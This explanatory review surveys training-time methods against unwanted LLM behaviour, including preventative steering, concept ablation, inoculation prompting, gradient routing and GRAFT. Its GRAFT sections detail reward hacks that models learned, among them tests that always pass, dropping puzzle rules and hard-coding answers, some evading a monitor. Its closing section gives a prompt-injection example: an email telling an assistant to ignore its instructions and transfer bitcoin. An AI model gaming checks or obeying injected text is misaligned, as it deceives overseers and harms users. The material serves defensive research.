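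In the toy model, when the data is clean ($c = 0$), steering with $\alpha = 1$ pushes $a$ down to −1, so the finished model should show less of the trait than it did originally. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, observed this on Qwen2.5-7B. When they fine-tuned it on normal medical answers or on its own answers, preventative steering lowered its sycophancy and hallucination scores from their original levels to about zero. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

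In their main experiment, Chen and Arditi tested whether a model can learn new facts without hallucinating more. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts dated after its training data ended, each in 20 phrasings. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering during training with a coefficient of 1.25 brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy on the facts at 79%, so the model missed about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned. Steering the finished model instead took a coefficient of 2.0 to do the same, and accuracy on the facts fell to 37%. Steering during training also preserved MMLU accuracy, which steering the finished model substantially reduced.

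### A safety audit

MMLU measures knowledge, so a stable score is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, November 2026) tested refusal on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that induces either sycophancy or hallucination, and steered against that trait with 13 coefficients from 0 to 3. At each setting they measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, the harmfulness of answers on StrongREJECT, and compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest.

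The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with the strongest steering. All figures are percentages. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait.

| Trait and model | HarmBench attack success: no steering | HarmBench attack success: coefficient 3 | Trait expression: coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
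| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

Steering against hallucination restored refusals far more than it reduced hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, since the same models were much safer after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may largely have counteracted this effect. Refusals recovered only partly. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe requests leveled off at roughly 25–30% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% for the 14B model. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose again.

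With sycophancy, steering had mixed effects on safety. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench score did not change and its StrongREJECT score improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), but its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Llama became slightly worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed these changes.

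Steering also suppressed hallucination much less than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. At a coefficient of 1.25, which removed the increase in hallucination in their experiment, the models in the audit still scored above 96%. The coefficients are not comparable, because the training data differed and Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Each result in the audit also comes from one training run, and Tang and colleagues extrapolated the layers for the 14B model from the 7B model. The large drops for hallucination are more convincing than the shifts of a few points for sycophancy.

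### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach by preventing the model from using an unwanted concept while it learns the task.

The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the task and compares its activations with the original's. Principal component analysis finds candidate directions, the ones in which the activations differ most. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into simpler features, can supply the candidates instead. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

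The developer then fine-tunes the original model while removing those directions from the residual stream at a few layers. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, the operation is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - QQ^{\top}h$$

For example, removing the single direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). This erases whatever the earlier layers add along that direction, so adding more cannot reduce the loss, and the gradient does not push the weights to do so. The finished model runs without the removal.

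Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that, in models fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B. The developer has to find and interpret new directions for every model, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether the method works across a wider range of model sizes and families.

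*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and used the differences in its activations to find the directions to remove. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers to other questions misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing Nadaf's directions after training instead eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

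But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for that narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score and the misalignment rate come from the same judge ratings, so a general shift toward good behavior would change both. The experiment therefore shows that the method can block bad behavior completely, but not that it can let a model learn a task without the side effects.

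Concept ablation was also less successful against another side effect, the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, which can reveal the training topic. When *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested it, the traces became modestly weaker but remained substantial in every model.

Removing a direction has a very different effect from steering away from it. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a vector for misalignment. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model, averaged over three runs each. Subtracting random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate. The same happens in the toy model, where training with $\alpha = -1$ raises $a$ to 2 to compensate, and the excess remains once the subtraction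 stops. With removal, compensating would not reduce the training loss. A developer who gets the vector's sign wrong could therefore make the model worse than doing nothing would.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. In the version that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues describe in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the developer gives each training example a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the prompt out after training. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers in capitalized Spanish. With the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in the training data, the model almost never answered in Spanish afterward. It still learned to capitalize its answers, though less reliably than when trained without the prompt.

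The explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish answers produce little loss, so training changes the weights less. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, a more specific prompt telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers ran the GPT-4.1 experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gives no access to activations.

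*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) usually puts the instruction in the user's message. In one experiment, Qwen-2-7B was trained on coding answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected value instead of solving the problem. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Riché and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the method in production reinforcement learning, where it cut emergent misalignment from this kind of cheating by 75–90%.

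How well the method works depends on the wording of the prompt. To reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2B, Wichers and colleagues told the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. They recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior in the model before training. In four of the five cases they tested, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the prompt worked (0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the base model did not follow the instructions at all, so the rule could not help.

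More seriously, the model may learn to show the trait only under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with "You write insecure code", a prompt not used in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks unsafe training data with an invented word. Misalignment on questions similar to the training data rose from 0.21 by default to 0.51 when the system prompt mentioned a quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training, and that similar wording predicts this less well.

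More varied data may reduce this problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The other examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the inoculation prompt, which trains the model not to show the trait under similar prompts. The method still requires no change to the training code.

### Side-by-side tests

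Riché and colleagues compared all three methods in nine experiments on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every training set combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French while giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. The goal was to teach the first trait without the second. This is a harder test than preventing emergent misalignment from insecure code, where a method can do well just by limiting how broadly the model generalizes from anything it learns.

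On average, inoculation prompting preserved more of the wanted trait than preventative steering, which suppressed more of the unwanted one. Neither was better overall. Concept ablation offered a worse trade-off than either, but Riché and colleagues had changed how it finds its directions, which may have affected its score. The averages were very uncertain, and the ranking varied considerably between experiments.

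Access to activations helped most clearly when a prompt could not produce the unwanted trait. The researchers tested three such cases: a letter-shifting cipher the model did not know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model, which follows instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, and concept ablation did slightly better. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and hate speech but not for sycophancy.

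Riché and colleagues also proposed a fourth method, the inoculation adapter, which worked in all three cases. They first train a low-rank adapter to show the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. They discard the first adapter after training. This method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than the others on average, but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved under prompts that resembled the training prompt or even negated it. The basic version of the adapter created no new triggers of this kind in the three main tests.

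Inoculation prompting, which changes only the training data, can be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. A developer could therefore start with inoculation prompting, test the fine-tuned model under many different prompts, and turn to steering if no prompt brings out the trait before training.

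### Steering inside reinforcement learning

Steering can also help a model acquire a trait. Reinforcement learning alone makes little progress on behavior the model rarely shows, so *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steering to produce more of the desired behavior.

Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO) starts with 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model has rewritten in opposite styles, such as expert and elementary. The differences in activations give the steering vector. For each question, the model then writes a group of answers at different steering strengths $\beta$, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns

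$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward for a correct answer and $\alpha$ here sets the importance of the style. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the model without the vector. The model thus learns to produce unaided the answers it gave under steering.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, a correct answer earns 1, and the five answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in order of increasing $\beta$. Their rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 0, 1.15 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The correct answer at $\beta = 0.15$ gains the most probability. The answer at $\beta = 0.3$ has the strongest style but is wrong, so it scores below average and becomes less likely.

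Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give expert explanations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. VSPO raised the expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3 and accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Ordinary GRPO with an added reward for expert style reached an expertise score of 30.6 and accuracy of 63.5%. A prompt-based version, which asked for the style while the model wrote its answers but left the request out of the update, reached 30.5 and 59.2%. When the goal was elementary explanations on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a lower expertise score was better. The prompt-based version nearly matched VSPO on that score, with 20.1 against 19.9, but its accuracy was lower, at 76.4% against 84.5%.

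VSPO also raised accuracy on questions containing misleading user statements from 23.6% to 64.2%. The original model was misled so often that many groups of answers contained no correct one to reward, and steering made correct answers more common.

The style reward depends on the steering strength, not on the style of the answer itself. If the vector fails to produce the intended style, VSPO rewards the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues name the vector's quality as a key limitation. The developer mainly has to change the code that generates answers during training, because the update is ordinary GRPO on the model without the vector.

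## Can training control which weights learn a behavior?

Preventative steering and concept ablation try to keep an unwanted trait out of the weights. Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behavior or knowledge, but confines it to weights that the developer deletes after training. The data-only alternative is filtering, which removes the unwanted examples before training starts. Both gradient routing and filtering need labels to identify which examples to route or remove. Filtering is simpler if the labels are complete, so gradient routing is worth the extra code mainly if it handles unlabeled examples better than filtering does.

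### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. During backpropagation, the program multiplies the signal at chosen points in the network by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{v \to u}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

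Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a value inside the network, and the sum runs over every value $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, while setting one to 0 blocks the corresponding gradient. The forward pass stays the same, so the model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a model with 28 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. They wanted it to predict stories about forests badly and all other stories well. Forest stories made up 20% of the data, and the procedure had three steps:

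1. Expand: add new neurons to a few layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in forest stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering made the model most resistant to relearning from 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing left the model worse at predicting forest stories than filtering did, both before and after relearning. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

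In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed performance on web text more than on biology. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two biology documents, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement barely changed the biology figure (0.17), so the model had become worse at predicting more than just those tokens.

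### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain such results by *absorption*. Training on labeled examples creates features in the forget weights (those the developer can delete) that are useful for a wider class of text. These features help the model predict unlabeled examples of the same kind, which leaves little error, so the retain weights (those the developer keeps) have less to learn.

A toy model shows why a retain weight can learn less from unlabeled examples. Let the model's prediction be $r x_r + f x_f$, where $r$ is the retain weight, $f$ is a forget weight, and $x_r$ and $x_f$ measure how strongly their inputs respond to the text. If the correct value is 1 and the remaining error is $e$, a training step changes $r$ in proportion to $e x_r$ and $f$ in proportion to $e x_f$. Suppose training on labeled examples has already brought $f x_f$ to 0.9, while $r$ is still 0. On an unlabeled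 example, $e$ is then 0.1 instead of 1, so $r$ changes a tenth as much as it would have at the start. If $x_f$ is 3 and $x_r$ is 1, $r$ also gets a smaller share of each update, because $f$ changes three times as much.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model. The tokens that became most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

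DEMix, an alternative that failed, also fits the explanation. It gives each type of data its own module and runs only the matching one. Unlabeled forest stories therefore ran through the module for ordinary stories, and the forest module, which was not running, could not help reduce the error on them. Deleting the forest module removed knowledge of forests only when every forest story was labeled.

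### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every transformer block, it reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons as forget weights. All other weights are retain weights. The program divides the training data into three subsets and treats each differently:

| Subset | Contents | Weights in the forward pass | Weights that update |
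|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Examples labeled as the target subject | All | Forget weights only |
| Unlabeled | Everything the labeler is unsure about | All | Both |
| Retain | Examples confidently labeled as other subjects | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |

The model learns to predict text in the retain subset with the forget weights set to zero, which prepares it for their deletion. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero permanently.

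Cloud and colleagues' version of gradient routing blocks gradients partway through backpropagation, which also distorts the gradients of earlier weights. Labeled examples can still change some of the weights the method should protect. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the optimizer step.

**Removing a language.** Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid some of the Spanish stories in the unlabeled subset to imitate a labeler that misses them. Whatever share of the Spanish was hidden, masking left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. With 1% hidden, masking removed Spanish nearly as well as a perfect filter. The masked model's English was slightly worse, about as good as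 the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

To measure how much Spanish reached the retain weights, the researchers defined *leakage*. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model. Leakage is that amount divided by the number of hidden Spanish tokens. When they hid 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses.

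Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, across four sizes. In the largest, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish hidden. This is encouraging for larger models, though even the largest tested was tiny. The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which inflates the loss. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in the leakage measurements.

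Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the updates that unlabeled text produced in each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the forget weights than English text did, as absorption predicts. But in the retain weights, the two languages produced updates of similar size. They suspect that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not test this.

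**Removing biology.** The second experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, so the labeling errors were natural, such as biology facts in articles about medicine. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

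The table gives each final loss in terms of training compute. A value of 10% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 10% less compute than its full training run. A high value is good for biology and bad for everything else.

| Text | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

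Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and preserved much more knowledge of neighboring subjects. Its penalty on general knowledge was 6% according to the main text and 5% according to part of the appendix. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same compute.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the ordinary model's. The test included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject.

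| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU and about as resistant as filtering. A weaker model might take longer to relearn simply because it is weaker, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the model trained with the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

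The default settings also hindered learning before deletion. With the forget weights still in place, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser configuration reduced this shortfall to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%. A developer who wants to offer both a full and a safe version would have to accept weaker removal.

### Several removable modules

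*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject. A developer could then give a vetted laboratory a model with the virology modules and delete them for everyone else.

The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the network only half the time. During training on general text, a random module was sometimes switched on so that the model would work with or without it.

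With complete labels, GRAM and a simpler method both performed about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects. The simpler method trains one model on filtered data and then adds a low-rank adapter for each sensitive subject. A developer whose pipeline already supports adapters could use it without editing any gradients.

GRAM's advantage appeared when half of the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on the removed subjects is better. GRAM scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. Switching on all four GRAM modules together did not reduce performance, whereas combining the adapters made the model worse on every subject.

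The group trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. These runs had complete labels, so they do not show whether GRAM's advantage with missing labels holds at 5 billion parameters. The results at 2 and 5 billion also come from one run each. Roland and colleagues say it is not known how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would affect the separation, and that Anthropic, whose researchers took part, had not used the method in its production models as of July 2026.

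### GRAFT: routing in reinforcement learning

If a developer lowers the reward for responses that a monitor flags as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading), training favors the hacks that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights learn from each response.

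The original model stays frozen. Each feed-forward layer gets two sets of extra neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, and only these learn. One training step works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts a batch of tasks and receives the ordinary reward.
2. The monitor flags some of the responses as hacks. These update only the forget adapter, at double strength. The other responses update both adapters.
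3. With only the retain adapter on, the model attempts tasks from an *anchor environment*, which resembles the main one but offers no opportunity to hack. These responses update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor environment trains the model in the form people will use. The doubling compensates for the blocked updates to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

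GRAFT also changes how GRPO rates responses against their group. Suppose a group has two flagged hacks with rewards of 1, and two unflagged responses with rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO would rate the unflagged responses +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT instead uses the average reward of the unflagged responses, 0.5, which gives them balanced ratings of +0.5 and −0.5.

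### Why ordinary Adam would cancel the routing

Most language-model training uses some form of the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its squared gradient. Each update is proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Doubling a weight's gradient at every step doubles both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so the update stays the same.

Suppose each of ten responses produces a gradient of 1 for one weight in each adapter, and the monitor flags eight of them. Ignore the anchor tasks. Without routing, the average gradient is 1 for both weights. With routing, the retain weight learns from only two responses, so its gradient is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0)/10 = 0.2. The forget weight's gradient is (2 × 1 + 8 × 2)/10 = 1.8. Once Adam's averages have settled, the updates are as follows, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

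| | Retain weight | Forget weight |
|---|---|---|
| Routed gradient | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary Adam divides by | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Resulting update | $1\,\eta$ | $1\,\eta$ |
| GRAFT divides by | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting update | $0.2\,\eta$ | $1.8\,\eta$ |

Under ordinary Adam, the retain weight would still learn only from the two unflagged responses, but five times as fast as intended. If one of them were an undetected hack, the retain adapter would learn the hack five times as fast too. GRAFT avoids this by calculating $v$ from the gradient the weight would have had without routing. A developer therefore has to modify the optimizer as well as the gradients.

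### Qwen3-8B and undetected hacks

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle, in which it had to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target. The model returned both its solution and a program to test it, and earned full reward if the two agreed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number can be used only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every test that always passes and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that included some cheating, and it cheated 4.7% of the time.

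With a reward penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always pass, but in about 26% of its responses it removed the rule about reusing numbers instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. After GRAFT, the model hacked 1.6% of the time, averaged over eight runs. It solved 79.2% of the problems on a version of the puzzle that does not allow hacking, up from 60.2% before training.

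Two controls show which parts of GRAFT mattered here. When both adapters learned from every response, the finished model solved about as many problems but hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing was essential to keeping the hack rate low. Without the anchor environment, the model hacked 0.4% of the time and solved 77.8% of the problems, neither significantly different from full GRAFT.

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and models trained with either method solved fewer problems than models trained with GRAFT. But when Ward and colleagues made hacking possible on only half of the prompts, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. It was also at a small disadvantage, because they tuned the learning rate only for the other two methods.

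### Six toy environments

To vary the conditions, the researchers trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point, and the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earn an unintended bonus of 0.1. The monitor misses "indeed", and the model trained with a reward penalty learned to say it consistently.

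Across the six environments, penalties and filtering removed the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced both kinds more than any other method tested, while improving on the original model's task performance. When the monitor caught only one in ten of the detectable hacks, models trained with GRAFT also hacked less than models trained with the penalty, although they often did worse on the task.

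The anchor environment mattered much more here than in the number puzzle. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's level in a third. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor environments for such a small model, so they reused the main environment and penalized flagged hacks during anchor tasks. This exposed the retain adapter to a penalty, though on far fewer responses than in ordinary penalty training.

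GRAFT failed in some variations:

- In an addition task, switching which hacks the monitor could detect left the finished model hacking about 60% of the time. What the forget adapter learned from detected hacks did not carry over to the undetected ones.
- In a sorting task, the model could earn a reward by copying the list unsorted. When the researchers removed an instruction that helped it tell hackable prompts from the rest, it copied every list. It never produced a sorted list for training to reward, and GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty worked slightly better.

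GRAFT can also delete useful skills. Honest responses update both adapters, so part of what the model learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter.

### A test with a 32-billion-parameter agent

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. They labeled a random 20% of the hacking records and routed those to the forget adapter.

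On 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, the GRAFT model never hacked when a prompt told it to look for exploits. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30% of the time. Without routing, the hack rate was about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Without that prompt, the advantage mostly disappeared. With almost every method, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each result comes from one training run. Ward and colleagues also point out that ignoring an instruction to hack may be undesirable, because the model then isn't doing what its user asked.

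### What keeps undetected hacks out?

Absorption is only one possible explanation for GRAFT's results. In the number puzzle, the model with both adapters learned the detected hack, writing tests that always pass, and the other hacks never became common. The detected hack already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from discovering new ones. This lack of incentive cannot explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because the training records were fixed in advance. It also doesn't explain the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

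The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks likely in advance, so that they produce smaller updates, as in inoculation prompting. Cloud and colleagues count this as part of absorption, whereas Ward and colleagues use the word only to mean that the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. In the 32-billion-parameter test, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, which stays fixed while the model learns the task, so making the hacks likely in advance is probably not the whole explanation. But when the group measured gradients in toy environments, the two adapters did not separate as clearly as the two groups of weights had in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

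The forget adapter from the number puzzle learned something broader than the hack that the monitor flagged. On programming problems with a similar format, the model with both adapters wrote the expected answers directly into its code in 30.8% of responses, compared with 8.8% for the original model. This hack was impossible in the puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 7.6%. When the researchers changed the prompt format further, the extra hacking appeared in only one of five variants.

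All the reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors, in environments the researchers chose because penalties fail there. The experiments did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. They also did not test multi-turn tasks or language-model judges, which are a likely choice for real training and make less predictable mistakes.

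## Can a model's architecture separate instructions from data?

In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction hidden in text that it should only process. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to find the details of a talk in their inbox. One email, sent by an attacker, tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and transfer one bitcoin. The assistant should treat this email as text to search, but may obey it instead.

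Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, this attack comes from an outsider through something the model reads. It is most dangerous when the model works as an agent that can use tools to send messages, spend money or run code. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, listed prompt injection as the top threat from 2023 to 2026.

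A developer can train the model on examples of injections until it learns to ignore them, which requires only data. The developer can instead change the architecture so that every token is marked with its source. This change separates the model's inputs, unlike gradient routing, which stores different things the model learns in different weights.

### Why standard models lack a mark

A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The word "transfer" gets the same embedding whether the user or an attacker wrote it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the model also receives each token's position, but no information about the authority of its source.

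Chat software separates messages with delimiters, special tokens that mark where a user's message or a tool's output begins. Wu and colleagues argue that the influence of this information may fade over a long document because only a few tokens carry it, and that attackers can exploit the delimiters by copying them. The model has to infer from context which of the other tokens are commands. When Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes became reliable only after several layers.

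### Segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues' method, instructional segment embedding (ISE), learns one vector for each of four roles: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The model adds the role's vector to the embedding of every token:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, "transfer" had the embedding (3, 1), and the data role had the vector (0.5, −1). If "transfer" came from an email, the first layer would receive the sum, (3.5, 0). In Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, four roles add only 16,384 parameters.

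The mark can fade as the text passes through the layers. In a model with ISE, Zverev and colleagues' probes identified roles perfectly at the start, but in later layers they were about as accurate as in a model without ISE. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) introduces AIR, which adds a separate learned role vector at every layer to try to prevent this. For Llama 3.1 8B with three roles, AIR adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model.

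### ASIDE

ASIDE (architecturally separated instruction-data embeddings) leaves instruction tokens alone and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, the embedding of "transfer" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 3\end{pmatrix}$$

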